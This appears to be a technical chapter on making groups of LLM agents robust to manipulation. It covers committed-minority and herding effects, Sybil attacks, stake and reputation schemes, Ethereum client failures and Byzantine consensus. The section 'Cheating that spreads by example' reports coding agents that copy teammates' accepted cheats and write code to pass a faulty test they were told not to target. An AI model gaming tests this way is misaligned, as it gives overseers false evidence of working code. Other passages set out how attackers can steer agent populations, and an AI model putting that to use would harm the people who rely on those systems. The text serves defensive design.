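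Ashery and colleagues then took populations that had already agreed on a name and made some agents always use the other name. They looked for the smallest number of these committed agents that could convert everyone else.

| Model | Agents in the population | Committed agents needed against the favoured name | Committed agents needed against the other name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
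| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

An attacker may need one agent or none to push a population towards the name its model already favours, but pushing it away from that name can take a majority. The figures for Llama 3 aren't fully comparable with the others, because its agents remembered three interactions instead of five and each test had only three runs. All four models are also old, so the table is better evidence that thresholds vary than of any current model's threshold.

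Population size also affects whether an early lead decides the outcome. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) recorded how likely four models were to choose each of two words after every possible history, then used those probabilities to simulate larger populations. In small populations, the word that happened to get an early lead often won. Above a certain size, every population that reached agreement settled on the word its model favoured. That size ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the pair of words. With one pair, GPT-4o populations chose the favoured word 63% of the time at the smallest size shown and every time at the largest. The simulations had no committed agents, but they show that a test on 24 agents can fail to predict how 1,000 will behave.

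### Stubborn agents that prevented agreement

*Network Topology Does Not Matter* (Dhayalkar, 2026) appears to report the opposite result. Dhayalkar told eight open-weight models (0.5 to 9 billion parameters) how confident they had been in a claim and how confident a peer was, then recorded their revised confidence. The claims included true statements, common myths and open questions. Dhayalkar then used these responses to simulate populations of 10,000 agents for 30 rounds, with up to 10% of the agents fixed at 95% confidence that a claim was true.

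The stubborn agents changed the population's average belief by at most 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. They mainly reduced how often the population agreed. When their share rose from 0% to 10%, the proportion of runs ending in agreement fell from 100% to 83% for Gemma 3 4B, from 91% to 17% for Qwen2.5 3B and from 100% to 0% for Llama 3.1 8B.

If every ordinary agent had moved halfway towards a random peer in each round, as in one version of DeGroot's model, 10% stubborn agents would have closed about 5% of the remaining gap between the others' average belief and their own per round. Over thirty rounds, an average belief of 0.3 would have risen to about 0.8. The measured models did not simply average, however. Some became more confident in almost any claim, and others drifted towards rejecting false ones. These tendencies affected a population's final beliefs far more than the stubborn agents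 did.

The drop in agreement is harder to interpret. Dhayalkar counted a run as agreement if the standard deviation of the beliefs was below 0.12. If that calculation includes the stubborn agents and the other 90% all hold the same belief x, the standard deviation is 0.3 × (0.95 − x), which is above 0.12 whenever x is below 0.55. Ordinary agents that unanimously reject a claim would then count as failing to agree. This measure may therefore exaggerate how much the stubborn agents divided the others, but it can't easily explain the whole drop, because none of Llama's runs ended in agreement even though its populations stayed confident in true claims.

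Dhayalkar's results also conflict less with Ashery and colleagues' results than they seem to. Dhayalkar tested committed minorities of at most 10%, and in six of the eight cases in Ashery and colleagues' table, 10% wouldn't have been enough to move the population either. In the other two, the population's model favoured the name that the committed agents were pushing.

The tasks differed in several other ways, each of which probably made Dhayalkar's agents harder to convert:

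- An agent in the naming game must choose one name, so a small change in its history can reverse its choice completely. An agent reporting a confidence can move a little and stop.
- The naming game rewards matching and penalises mismatches. Dhayalkar's prompt asked for calibrated estimates and offered nothing for agreeing.
- Either name is as good as the other. A model may already know that goldfish remember things for longer than three seconds, and that knowledge can pull it back after each exchange.
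- In the naming game, an agent sees several past interactions at once. Dhayalkar's simulated agents responded only to their current belief and one peer, so they couldn't notice that they kept hearing the same view.

The models also differed, and Dhayalkar's were much smaller. No experiment has changed these features one at a time, so it isn't clear which matters most. Running the same model on both tasks, with committed shares from 5% to 50%, would help settle this. Until then, Dhayalkar's result is some reassurance about small minorities that argue over facts, but not about minorities that push a convention.

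### How an early lead grows

An option can also take over a population without committed supporters if later agents see what earlier ones chose. Suppose each new agent recommends one of two products by copying a random earlier recommendation. If the first 30 recommendations split 20 to 10, the leading product has a 97% chance of staying ahead in the long run, even if that split was luck.

Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, looked for this effect in 168,480 agents across 13 models. Each agent in turn chose four of 48 newly written songs by title, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. For each model, one population of 1,440 agents worked without seeing any recommendations, to measure each song's appeal to that model. Another sixteen populations of 720 agents each saw how many recommendations every song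 had received. In eight of these sixteen, the most recommended songs also appeared at the top of the list.

When the songs were listed in random order, for 12 of the 13 models the choices of the first 30 agents (about 4% of the population) predicted a song's later popularity better than its independent appeal did. When popular songs were listed first, this was true for all 13.

More capable models followed the crowd less. When popular songs came first, a model's score on a general capability index had a correlation of −0.85 with how far its populations departed from their independent choices. GPT-5's populations departed about as far as people had in an earlier experiment, and Gemma 3 4B's more than eight times as far as GPT-5's. Even so, capable models didn't reliably recover from a bad start. The models' choices showed no consistent movement back towards the songs' independent appeal, as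 human choices had in 15 of 16 groups. The comparison with people is rough, because they listened to songs by real bands and could sample as many as they liked.

Hashemi and colleagues included no attackers, but their results suggest that an attacker should act early. An agent that votes among the first 30 affects what hundreds of later agents see, while one that votes last affects only the final count. A designer can remove this advantage by hiding the counts until every agent has chosen. If agents need the counts to do their work, showing the options in random order should help, because in 12 of the 13 models, ordering them by popularity moved choices further from those made independently.

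### Cheating that spreads by example

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied whether programming agents copy a teammate's cheating when they can see a record of the team's finished work. One of the tests that checked each program expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions prohibited writing code to fit particular tests and told agents to report any task they couldn't complete as specified. An agent cheated if it wrote code specifically to pass the faulty test.

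In teams running GPT-5.6 Luna, 94% of agents cheated after the record showed a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% when it showed only honest work. In a later test that varied how many accepted cheats agents saw, GPT-4.1 cheated 9% of the time when it saw none and 86% when it saw one. For GPT-5.6 Terra, the rates were 17% and 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

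Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the previous work of six neighbours, without labels showing which work had passed. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest work. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. Where the honest planted agents stayed silent, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds.

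The planted cheater can't have caused all of this. It had six neighbours, so at most 3% of the 191 agents in each network that weren't planted could have seen its work when 11% were already cheating. Seeing honest teammates fail may also have led agents to cheat. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, while none did when the record was empty. The cheating in the networks didn't carry over to a new problem, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

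The planted cheater didn't need to persuade other agents to copy it. In one of the team experiments, 54 of 84 agents copied an unlabelled cheat when the cheater said nothing about it, and 53 of 84 did when the cheater recommended it. The cheater had no plan for the group, so this wasn't steering in the strict sense, but an attacker could use the same effect deliberately by getting one bad example accepted into a shared record.

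Catching the cheat afterwards gave limited protection. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw those cheats in the record cheated too. After a warning from an honest agent, 20% of agents cheated if the record hadn't yet labelled the cheat, but 82% did if it had already marked the cheat as accepted. In the networks, the share of cheaters after three rounds was 12% with warnings and 30% without. Vaid suggests marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, so that bad examples don't gain approval.

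### Choosing a threshold for a particular system

The share of a population that has adopted an option doesn't by itself predict what the next agent will do. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, asked a Mistral 7B model whether to share political posts after telling it how many of the accounts it followed had done so. When two of ten accounts had shared a post, the model shared it at most 1% of the time. When 20 of 100 had, it did so 20% to 94% of the time, depending on the post. In one type of network with 1,000 agents, the percentage of agents that had to share a post at the start for it to reach half the population ranged from 6% to 21% across four posts.

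Baumann and Starnini could nevertheless predict these tipping points by measuring how a single agent responded to each post and each number of contacts. The calculation is simplest when every agent sees the same population-wide share and can revise its choice repeatedly. Let x be the share currently using the attacker's option, and F(x) the probability that an ordinary agent chooses it after seeing that share. If a share c of the population is committed, the total share in the next round is c + (1 − c)F(x). The option keeps spreading past x only if this is larger than x, which means that

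c > (x − F(x)) / (1 − F(x)).

The threshold is the largest value of the right-hand side over all x. Suppose tests of a single agent gave the following results for two requests.

| Share already using the option | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request 1: chance that an agent adopts it | 1% | 5% | 15% | 35% | 60% |
| Request 1: committed share needed to get past this point | 9% | 16% | 18% | 8% | 0% |
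| Request 2: chance that an agent adopts it | 5% | 12% | 30% | 50% | 70% |
| Request 2: committed share needed to get past this point | 5% | 9% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The threshold is about 18% for the first request and 9% for the second, although the same agents answer both. In a population of 24, that is five agents for the first and three for the second. An attacker will choose the easier request if possible, so the designer should use the lowest threshold found among the requests that matter. Ashery and colleagues' results show that the tests should also cover both directions of change. The tests should include the history, labels and rewards the agents will see in use.

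The formula doesn't apply if agents see only their own neighbours. In *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, Itkin (2026) replaced each language model with a simple fitted rule and tracked only the population's average. This worked well when all agents responded to the same signal, and the error shrank as the population grew. When agents responded to local signals, the error could persist or even increase. The designer must then simulate the actual network and measure the response for each number of neighbours, as Baumann and Starnini did. The designer can check the prediction with a few runs of real agents.

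A threshold for committed agents should also state a time limit. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (Shymanski, Springer and Sen, 2026) simulates committed agents that move around a network while the others follow the majority near them. In many configurations, the whole population eventually switched, and the number of committed agents mainly affected how long that took. A useful safety claim might be, for example, that four committed agents in a population of 24 can't overturn an established choice within 30 rounds. If the agents will run for 3,000 rounds without a reset, the designer has to test that case separately.

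## Deciding who gets a seat and how much each seat counts

A limit such as four committed agents out of 24 gives the number of agents an attacker needs, but not how hard it is to get them. The same is true of f, the square-root rule and the steering number. If one company can register ten agents under ten names, or one software fault can change ten votes, a group that withstands nine bad agents isn't safe from one bad company or one fault. The designer therefore has to know who controls each agent and what it runs on.

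### One party under many names

In a *Sybil attack*, one party enters a group under many names. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) described the problem for networks of computers that store files for strangers. Such a network keeps copies of a file on several machines so that no single owner can destroy it. If one owner is behind all of these apparently separate machines, that owner can destroy every copy.

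Douceur argued that strangers can't reliably show that they are distinct unless a trusted authority vouches for them. The only direct proof is to do something together that one of them couldn't do alone. For example, the system can send every applicant a puzzle that takes most of a computer's power to solve in time. Douceur proved that such tests have four limits, illustrated here with small numbers:

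- A party with ten times the resources of the weakest member can pass as ten members.
- If applicants take the test at different times, one party can take it repeatedly under as many names as it likes.
- If members can vouch for newcomers and five vouchers are enough, five colluding members can admit any number of invented ones.
- If honest members run their tests at different times, even a weak attacker can gain several seats. With 100 honest members and five vouchers per seat, the attacker shows a different name to each of 20 groups of five and gets 20 seats.

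If each faulty party can hold g seats, a system that tolerates a share φ of faulty seats tolerates only a share φ/g of faulty parties. For example, a group that tolerates faults in a third of its seats tolerates only one faulty party in 30 if each faulty party can hold ten seats.

The puzzle also has to be easy enough for the smallest honest operator to solve, so a large operator can always solve it many times. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* sorted 90 papers that mention the problem. It found that resource tests were the most common proposal and that no general solution existed.

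### Authority, stake and reputation

An authority can check who owns each agent before admitting it. This suits a company that runs its own review panel, since it already knows which agents it has deployed. In an open system, anyone who bribes the authority or steals its credentials can create any number of seats.

Some systems depend on an authority without their designers noticing. Douceur's example is a storage network that identified machines partly by their internet addresses, and so relied on the organisations that allocate them. An unrelated proposal to add a privacy feature to internet addresses would have removed much of the protection this gave. A rule of one seat per email account likewise makes the email provider the authority. Even a careful authority confirms only that two owners are different, and they can still collude or rent the same model.

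A *stake* is a deposit that an agent's owner can lose for misbehaving. If votes count in proportion to stake, an owner gains no voting weight by splitting a deposit among many accounts. Other weightings can reward splitting. For example, a designer might try to limit rich owners by making each account's weight the square root of its deposit. An owner with 100 coins would then have a weight of 10 in one account, but a total weight of 100 across a hundred accounts with one coin each.

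Weighting agents in proportion to their owners' deposits still lets an attacker buy control. If honest owners have deposited $1 million in total, anyone who deposits slightly more has a majority. A deposit deters an attack only if the owner would lose more than the attack would bring in and the system holds the money until the harm is discovered. A large deposit also isn't evidence that the agent is accurate.

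Reputation systems are meant to measure accuracy directly. *A Weighted Byzantine Fault Tolerance Consensus Driven Trusted Multiple Large Language Models* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2025) proposes one for networks of language models. The models judge one another's answers, and each model's vote is weighted by its trustworthiness and the quality of its answers. In the paper's simulations, this was more secure and more efficient than protocols with equal votes. But models that share a mistake may approve one another's wrong answers and so gain weight.

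An attacker can also build a good reputation by answering honestly, then use it for one attack. Suppose an agent's weight is the share of its last 100 decisions that it got right. An attacker that answers 99 routine questions correctly and lies on the hundredth never falls below 0.99. An honest agent that is wrong 5% of the time has a weight of about 0.95, so the attacker's vote counts for more on the question it lies about. The adaptive attacker in Abedini and colleagues' experiment used a similar strategy, answering the warm-up questions correctly.

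It helps to keep a separate record for high-stakes decisions and to cap the weight any owner can build up, though the cap again requires knowing who owns each agent. An agent with a ruined reputation can regain influence under a new name unless newcomers start with little weight, but that rule also makes it hard for honest newcomers to correct an established group.

### Robots that pay to be heard

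Strobel, Pacheco and Dorigo (2023), in *Robot swarms neutralize harmful Byzantine robots using a blockchain-based token economy*, combined a price for each contribution with a reward for good ones. Their robots drove around on a floor of black and white tiles and had to agree on the percentage that was white, which was 25%. A program stored on a blockchain, a shared record that the robots maintained themselves, ran the economy:

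1. Every robot receives a basic income in crypto tokens, at longer and longer intervals.
2. A robot spends tokens to submit an estimate.
3. The program rejects estimates that are outliers and rewards the robots whose estimates it accepts.
4. A robot whose estimates it keeps rejecting runs out of tokens and can no longer influence the result.

In swarms of 24 physical robots, where up to nine were Byzantine and always reported 0% white, the median error stayed below 2.2 percentage points. In tests where a quarter of the robots were Byzantine, it stayed below 2.1 points, compared with more than 6.5 for a calculation that did not reject outliers. In simulated swarms of up to 120 robots, it stayed below three points. The Byzantine robots' share of the incoming tokens started at 25% and fell towards zero. Swarms with more Byzantine robots took longer to settle on an answer.

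The economy also penalised some honest robots. In one run, two of them earned far less than the others because their first estimates, based on only a few tiles, were inaccurate. More seriously, the program rewards closeness to the group's estimate because it has no access to the true value. If most of the honest robots had the same sensor fault, the program would reward them and bankrupt the accurate ones.

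Strobel and colleagues acknowledge that smarter attackers could get around their rules. They also fixed the membership before each run. In an open swarm, a Sybil attacker would collect a basic income for each name it invented.

### Counting by owner and by shared component

A designer can keep a register with one row per agent and columns for its owner, provider, model, prompt and data sources. Each column gives a different way to group the agents into parties. The *Nakamoto coefficient* is the smallest number of parties that together hold enough weight to break the system. Balaji Srinivasan and Leland Lee proposed it in 2017 to compare blockchains. The designer calculates it by adding up the votes each party controls, sorting the totals from largest to smallest, and counting how many it takes to reach the threshold.

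Suppose nine agents vote and five votes decide the outcome. Four providers host the agents, and each agent runs one of three models. Model X has open weights, so all four providers offer it.

| Provider | Agents on model X | Agents on model Y | Agents on model Z | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 5 | 2 | 2 | 9 |

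The coefficient is five if we count agents, two if we count providers, and one if we count models. Two providers are enough because provider A and any other provider host five agents between them. An attacker who breaks into agents one at a time has to break into five, but one who finds a sentence that reliably fools model X doesn't have to break into any.

Raising the quorum to seven increases the three coefficients to seven, three and two, but an outage at provider A alone would then stop the group.

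The coefficient is a steering number for certain success, counted in parties instead of agents, so it leaves out the help an attacker gets from honest mistakes. Counting by model still overstates the number of independent parties, because different model families often make the same mistakes.

### Listing which agents can fail together

Counting each column separately misses attacks that combine one provider with one model. *Synchronous Consensus for Dependent Process Failures* (Junqueira and Marzullo, 2003) replaces the single number f with a list of sets. A *core* is a set of agents whose risk of all failing is within a small limit chosen by the designer, and removing any agent would push the risk above that limit. A *survivor set* is a minimal set that contains at least one agent from every core. In every case the designer has allowed for, all the agents in at least one survivor set keep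 working correctly.

The first example has six computers that can fail only by crashing. Two are reliable and are at separate sites with separate managers. The other four share a room and a manager, and if one of them fails, all four do. Every core consists of both reliable computers and one from the room, because a second one from the room adds no protection. Each reliable computer is a survivor set by itself, and the four in the room together form the third.

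Since five of the six might crash, a designer limited to a single number would have to set f = 5. A standard protocol would then need at least five rounds of messages in the worst case to reach agreement, while running the protocol on one core takes only three.

The list can also reduce the number of agents needed when some may lie. In a second example, any two of agents a, b and c can fail together, but d and e each fail only alone. At most two agents fail, so the usual 3f + 1 rule would require seven, but five are enough if the network delivers messages on time. The general requirement is that no three of the sets that can fail cover the whole group. If three did, the group would be like three agents with one possible liar, and the 3f + 1 rule requires four. In this example, the sets {a, b}, {a, c} and {d} leave out e, and any other three sets also leave out at least one agent.

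To find cores quickly, Junqueira and Marzullo suggest giving each agent a colour for the component it shares with others and treating different colours as independent. Suppose the colours stand for models, each model fails on 1% of requests, and the designer accepts a one-in-100,000 risk that all the models in a core fail together. Two models both fail on one request in 10,000, which is too often, and three all fail on one in a million. A core therefore needs three models, and nine agents running only two models contain no core. For language models, the designer should use measured rates of joint failure instead of multiplying the individual rates.

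Finding the smallest core is computationally hard in general, but nine agents form only 512 subsets, so a program can check them all. Probabilities don't cover deliberate attacks, so the designer should also list every set of agents that one owner, one provider or one stolen password could control, however unlikely that seems.

### Shared software on Ethereum

Ethereum, a blockchain that records payments and runs programs, shows how shared components can affect a network designed to tolerate Byzantine faults. Its voters, called *validators*, each have a stake in its currency, ether. A block becomes final, meaning practically irreversible, after validators with at least two-thirds of the stake vote for it. Their operators run two programs, an execution client that processes transactions and a consensus client that handles voting. Separate teams write competing versions of both, much as in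 N-version programming.

On 24 February 2025, developers activated an upgrade on Holesky, a test network. Three of the five execution clients, Geth, Nethermind and Besu, had the wrong address configured for the contract that receives validators' deposits, so they accepted an invalid block that the other two rejected. About 70% of the network followed the wrong chain, according to *Testnet postmortems*, published by the developers of Prysm, a consensus client.

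The teams found the mistake in about an hour and released corrected software within three hours, but the network was down for about two weeks because rules meant to protect decisions from attackers made the mistake hard to undo. Seri-Levi explains in *The Pectra Holesky Incident* that so many validators had voted for the bad block that consensus clients ignored any chain without it. Operators had to set their software to reject that block. Validators that had voted for the wrong chain also faced a penalty if they then voted for the right one.

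Galaxy's *Ethereum All Core Developers Execution Call #206 Writeup* (2025) reports that only about 10% of the stake was on the valid chain three days after the upgrade. A coordinated rescue the next day reached 53%, short of the two-thirds required, and blocks became final again only on 10 March. Clearing the validators that had left or been expelled would have taken about a year, according to Beiko's *Holesky and Hoodi Testnet Updates* (2025), so the developers launched a replacement network. One developer on the call doubted that a rescue based on mass penalties could work on the main network, where validators would lose real money.

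Using different consensus clients didn't make up for sharing an execution client. The team behind Lodestar, one of the less common consensus clients, ran validators with about 6% of Holesky's stake. ChainSafe's *Lodestar Holesky Rescue Retrospective* reports that all of them used Geth as their execution client.

A later bug on the main network did much less damage because fewer validators shared the faulty program. On 4 December 2025, nearly all computers running the Prysm consensus client became overloaded while checking votes that probably came from out-of-date machines. Prysm's *Mainnet postmortems* reports that participation fell to 75% and that 18.5% of blocks were missing during the affected period. Participation recovered to above 95% in about four and a half hours. A faulty client with more than a third of the network would have temporarily stopped blocks from becoming final, and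 one with more than two-thirds could have finalised an invalid chain.

Eight days later, another consensus client, Lighthouse, may have had more than 56% of the network. At that share, the Nakamoto coefficient by consensus client was one for blocking and, if any other client had at least 11%, two for finalising an invalid chain.

### Penalties that grow when many offend together

Ethereum takes part of the stake of validators that contradict themselves, for example by casting two different votes for the same checkpoint. This is called *slashing*, and one part of the penalty depends on how many others offend at around the same time. eth2book.info's *Slashing* gives the formula as

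min(B, 3SB/T),

where B is the validator's stake, S is the total stake of validators slashed during the 18 days before and after its own slashing, and T is the total stake of all validators. If offenders hold 0.1% of the stake, each loses about 0.3% of its deposit through this part of the penalty. If they hold 10%, each loses 30%, and if they hold a third or more, each loses everything.

This penalizes correlated mistakes without requiring anyone to know who owns which account. *Supporting decentralized staking through more anti-correlation incentives* explains that a large operator's mistakes are likely to recur across all its accounts, even if it splits its stake among many names. An operator with 20% of the stake would lose 60% of its deposit if faulty software made every one of its accounts contradict itself. A small operator making the same mistake alone would lose almost nothing. Operators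 therefore have a reason to avoid software that many others use.

The penalty applies only to offences that a computer can prove from signed messages. A reviewer that wrongly approves a request hasn't contradicted itself, so its signed messages don't prove an offence. A similar penalty for reviewers would require determining later which approvals were wrong, and the deposits would have to stay locked until then. Honest reviewers would also lose the most on questions that nearly everyone finds hard, so they might abstain.

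Ethereum has a separate penalty for validators that don't vote. If blocks stop becoming final for more than four voting periods, about 26 minutes, these validators start to lose stake at an increasing rate, as Seri-Levi describes. The remaining validators can eventually regain two-thirds of the weight and continue. A group of agents could use the same idea to recover from a long provider outage, but an attacker that can keep honest agents offline would gain a larger share of the weight.

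### What diversity buys and costs

Using several different clients makes serious failures rarer but small ones more frequent. Suppose a client has a serious bug in 1% of weeks. If everyone uses the same client, the whole network fails in 1% of weeks. With five equally popular clients that fail independently, at least one fails in 4.9% of weeks, but two or more fail together in only 0.1%. Blocks can still become final when one client fails, because it has only 20% of the votes, but two failing clients have 40%, which is enough to stop them. The 0.1% figure holds only if clients fail independently, and on Holesky three of five clients failed together.

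A mix of designs can also give a network some protection in different kinds of emergency. In May 2023, Ethereum's main network twice stopped finalising blocks, for about 25 minutes and then for about an hour, when old votes overloaded two clients, Prysm and Teku. Another client, Lighthouse, discarded those votes and kept working. Prysm's engineers concluded that discarding them was the better choice on that occasion, but would have caused trouble if the network had split into competing chains.

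Each additional model or client needs its own testing, updates and staff who understand it. Making a panel of language models more diverse may mean accepting a weaker member, which can add more errors than its independence removes. Adding providers can make a group less dependent on any one company, but each new provider also sees the requests and could be malicious or compromised, which gives an attacker more places to enter.

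Sharing some components may still be worthwhile. After the Holesky failure, a developer proposed that all execution clients use one format for their network settings. A common format would make the settings easier to compare, but if every team copied the same file, one wrong address could misconfigure all five clients. The teams could avoid that by entering the addresses separately and comparing them before an upgrade.

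## Reaching agreement when some agents lie: Byzantine consensus

Knowing who controls each agent helps a designer choose f, the number of Byzantine agents the group must tolerate. The honest agents must reach the same decision even though Byzantine agents can tell each of them something different. *Byzantine consensus* protocols let them do this without a trusted vote counter, which an attacker could take over.

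### The generals and their orders

Pease, Shostak and Lamport (1980), in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, considered redundant computers that must settle on one clock time or sensor reading when each has a slightly different one. Each computer has a private value, sends messages to the others one at a time, and ends up with a list of everyone's values. They required two things:

- All honest agents end up with the same list.
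- The entry for each honest agent is the value that the agent really holds.

The entry for a Byzantine agent in the list can be anything, as long as every honest agent has the same one. If honest agents with identical lists apply the same rule, such as a majority vote, they get the same result.

Lamport and colleagues restated this as the *Byzantine generals problem*, which deals with one entry at a time. A commander sends an order to several lieutenants, and any of them, including the commander, may be a traitor. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order the commander sent. In a panel of reviewers, each agent takes a turn as commander, called the leader here, and reports its verdict to the others.

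### Why three agents can't cope with one liar

Engineers had generally assumed that three computers could tolerate one faulty one, as Lamport recalls in a note on the 1980 paper. To see why they can't, suppose leader L sends a verdict to A and B, who then tell each other what they received. Nobody signs anything. A hears "approve" from L, but B reports that L said "reject". Two situations could explain this:

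- L is honest and sent "approve" to both, and B is lying. A must then approve, because honest agents have to adopt an honest leader's verdict.
- L is lying and sent "approve" to A and "reject" to B, and B is reporting truthfully.

A has received the same messages in both situations, so it must approve in both. The same reasoning applies to B, which received "reject" directly from L and so must reject no matter what A reports. When L is the liar, the two honest agents therefore decide differently.

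Further discussion doesn't help, because a liar can keep up a consistent story. Lamport and colleagues warn readers to be suspicious of informal arguments like this one, since equally plausible ones have turned out to be wrong. Pease and colleagues gave a rigorous proof for any number of rounds of messages.

The result extends to larger groups. Suppose a protocol let six agents cope with two liars. Three computers could then run it by simulating two agents each. One faulty computer would control only two of the six agents, so the protocol would still work, and three computers would have coped with one liar. That is impossible, so the six-agent protocol cannot exist. The same argument rules out any protocol for 3f agents with f liars, so a group needs at least 3f + 1 agents to cope with f liars.

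Lamport and colleagues also proved that this limit applies to approximate agreement. If agents return scores that only need to end up close to one another, more than two-thirds of the agents must still be honest.

### Four agents, message by message

With a fourth agent, a two-round procedure works. Leader L sends its verdict to A, B and C. Each of them then tells the other two what it heard from L and adopts the majority verdict among its three reports.

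The table shows two cases. In the first, L is honest and sends "approve" to everyone, but C lies about what L sent. In the second, L lies, sending "approve" to A and C but "reject" to B.

| Liar | Honest agent | What L told it | What the others say L told them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | A | approve | B: approve, C: reject | approve |
| C | B | approve | A: approve, C: reject | approve |
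| L | A | approve | B: reject, C: approve | approve |
| L | B | reject | A: approve, C: approve | approve |
| L | C | approve | A: approve, B: reject | approve |

When C lies, A and B each have two true reports against one false one. When L lies, the other three are all honest, so they pass on what they heard and end up with the same three reports. If L had sent three different verdicts, there would be no majority, and all three would use the same default, such as rejecting the request. They also use the default in place of any message that fails to arrive.

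Reporting one agent's verdict this way takes three messages in the first round and six in the second. All four agents have to report, so a complete vote takes 36 messages. Afterwards, every honest agent has the same four verdicts and can count them, so a liar gets one vote, just as it would with a trusted counter.

Larger groups need more rounds because liars can also lie about what others relayed. Lamport and colleagues' procedure uses f + 1 rounds, and they cite a proof by Fischer and Lynch that no procedure can always work in fewer. The number of messages grows quickly. With seven agents and two liars, reporting a single verdict takes 156 messages (6 + 30 + 120), and a complete vote takes 1,092.

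### What signatures change

The three-agent group failed because B could misreport what L had said. Digital signatures prevent this, since nobody can alter a signed message without detection. If L signs "approve" for A and "reject" for B, A and B exchange the signed messages, see that L has contradicted itself, and apply the same default. If L is honest and signs only "approve", B can't produce a "reject" with L's signature, so A trusts the "approve".

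With more liars, they could still wait until the last round and show a contradictory verdict to only one honest agent, who would have no time to pass it on. Lamport and colleagues prevent this by making each agent add its signature before forwarding a message. A message that arrives in round f + 1 must carry the signatures of the leader and f other agents. If the leader is a liar, at most f − 1 of those others are, so at least one of them is honest and has already sent the message to everyone.

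With signatures, honest agents can agree on what the leader said no matter how many agents lie. A majority vote still needs at least 2f + 1 agents to outvote f liars. Signatures can't stop an agent from signing a false verdict about a request. The signed text should include the request number, or an attacker could reuse an old "approve" for a new request.

### Why slow networks bring back the one-third limit

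In these procedures, an agent must be able to tell when a message isn't coming. This requires a known limit on message delays and clocks that roughly agree. Those assumptions are reasonable inside an aircraft but not for agents that call language models over the internet. An agent that has sent nothing may have crashed, be staying silent on purpose, or be waiting for its model provider to respond.

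Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer (1988), in *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony*, worked out how many agents a group needs to reach agreement when message delays are unpredictable at first but eventually stay within a limit.

| Faults | Agents needed if delays have a known limit | Agents needed if delays only settle eventually |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes | Any number above f | 2f + 1 |
| Byzantine, with signatures | Any number above f | 3f + 1 |
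| Byzantine, without signatures | 3f + 1 | 3f + 1 |

Signatures therefore no longer reduce the number of agents needed. We can see why by asking how large the quorum, q, must be.

A group of n agents must be able to decide when all f Byzantine agents stay silent, so the quorum size q can be at most n − f. The group must also never make two conflicting decisions. Two quorums contain 2q votes from only n agents, so they share at least 2q − n agents. If this overlap is at least f + 1, it includes at least one honest agent. An honest agent doesn't vote for two conflicting proposals, so they can't both reach a quorum.

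The largest quorum allowed is q = n − f, and any two quorums of that size share at least n − 2f agents. Requiring n − 2f ≥ f + 1 gives n ≥ 3f + 1. In the smallest such group, n = 3f + 1, the quorum is 2f + 1 and any two quorums share at least f + 1 agents.

- For f = 1, there are four agents and a quorum is three. The quorums {A, B, C} and {B, C, D} share B and C, and at most one of them is a liar.
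- For f = 2, there are seven agents and a quorum is five. Two quorums contain ten votes, so they share at least three agents, of which at most two are liars.

A simple majority of four out of seven would not be safe, because two groups of four may share only one agent. If that agent is a liar, it can vote "approve" with one group and "reject" with the other. With three agents and f = 1, no quorum size works. A quorum of three lets one silent agent block every decision, and two quorums of two may share only the liar.

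A group needs seven agents to tolerate two liars, so adding a fifth or sixth agent to a group of four doesn't let it tolerate a second one. The larger group does need a larger quorum, of at least (n + f + 1)/2, rounded up, where n is the number of agents and f is the number of liars to be tolerated. A group of five that keeps a quorum of three is less safe than the original group of four.

Fischer, Lynch and Paterson (1985), in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process*, proved that if messages can take arbitrarily long and agents can't use clocks, no deterministic protocol can guarantee a decision when even one agent may crash. To work around this, some practical protocols always prevent conflicting decisions but guarantee a decision only once message delays stabilize. Others make random choices so that they reach a decision with probability 1.

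### Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance

Castro and Liskov (1999), in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, built a protocol of this kind that was fast enough for everyday services. It runs 3f + 1 copies of a service, such as a file server, and ensures that all honest copies carry out the same requests in the same order. One of the agents acts as leader. With four agents and f = 1, a request normally goes through these steps:

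1. A client sends the request to the leader.
2. The leader gives it the next number in the sequence and sends this proposal to the other three agents.
3. In the first voting round, called "prepare", each agent that accepts the proposal tells all the others. An agent accepts only one proposal per number from the same leader. It moves on when three agents support the proposal, counting the leader and itself.
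4. In the second round, called "commit", each agent that has moved on tells all the others. An agent carries out the request once it has three of these messages, counting its own.
5. Each agent sends its result to the client, which accepts a result when two agents report it, since at least one of them is honest.

By the overlap argument, the first round prevents a leader from getting two different requests accepted under the same number. The second round is needed in case the leader fails partway through. Suppose agent A carried out a request right after the first round, while messages to the other agents were still on their way. If the leader then failed, its replacement might not hear from A and could give the same number to a different request.

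With the second round, A acts only after three agents, at least two of them honest, have confirmed that they completed the first. A new leader must hear from three of the four agents before taking over, so it hears from at least one of those two honest agents, which has the votes to prove what happened.

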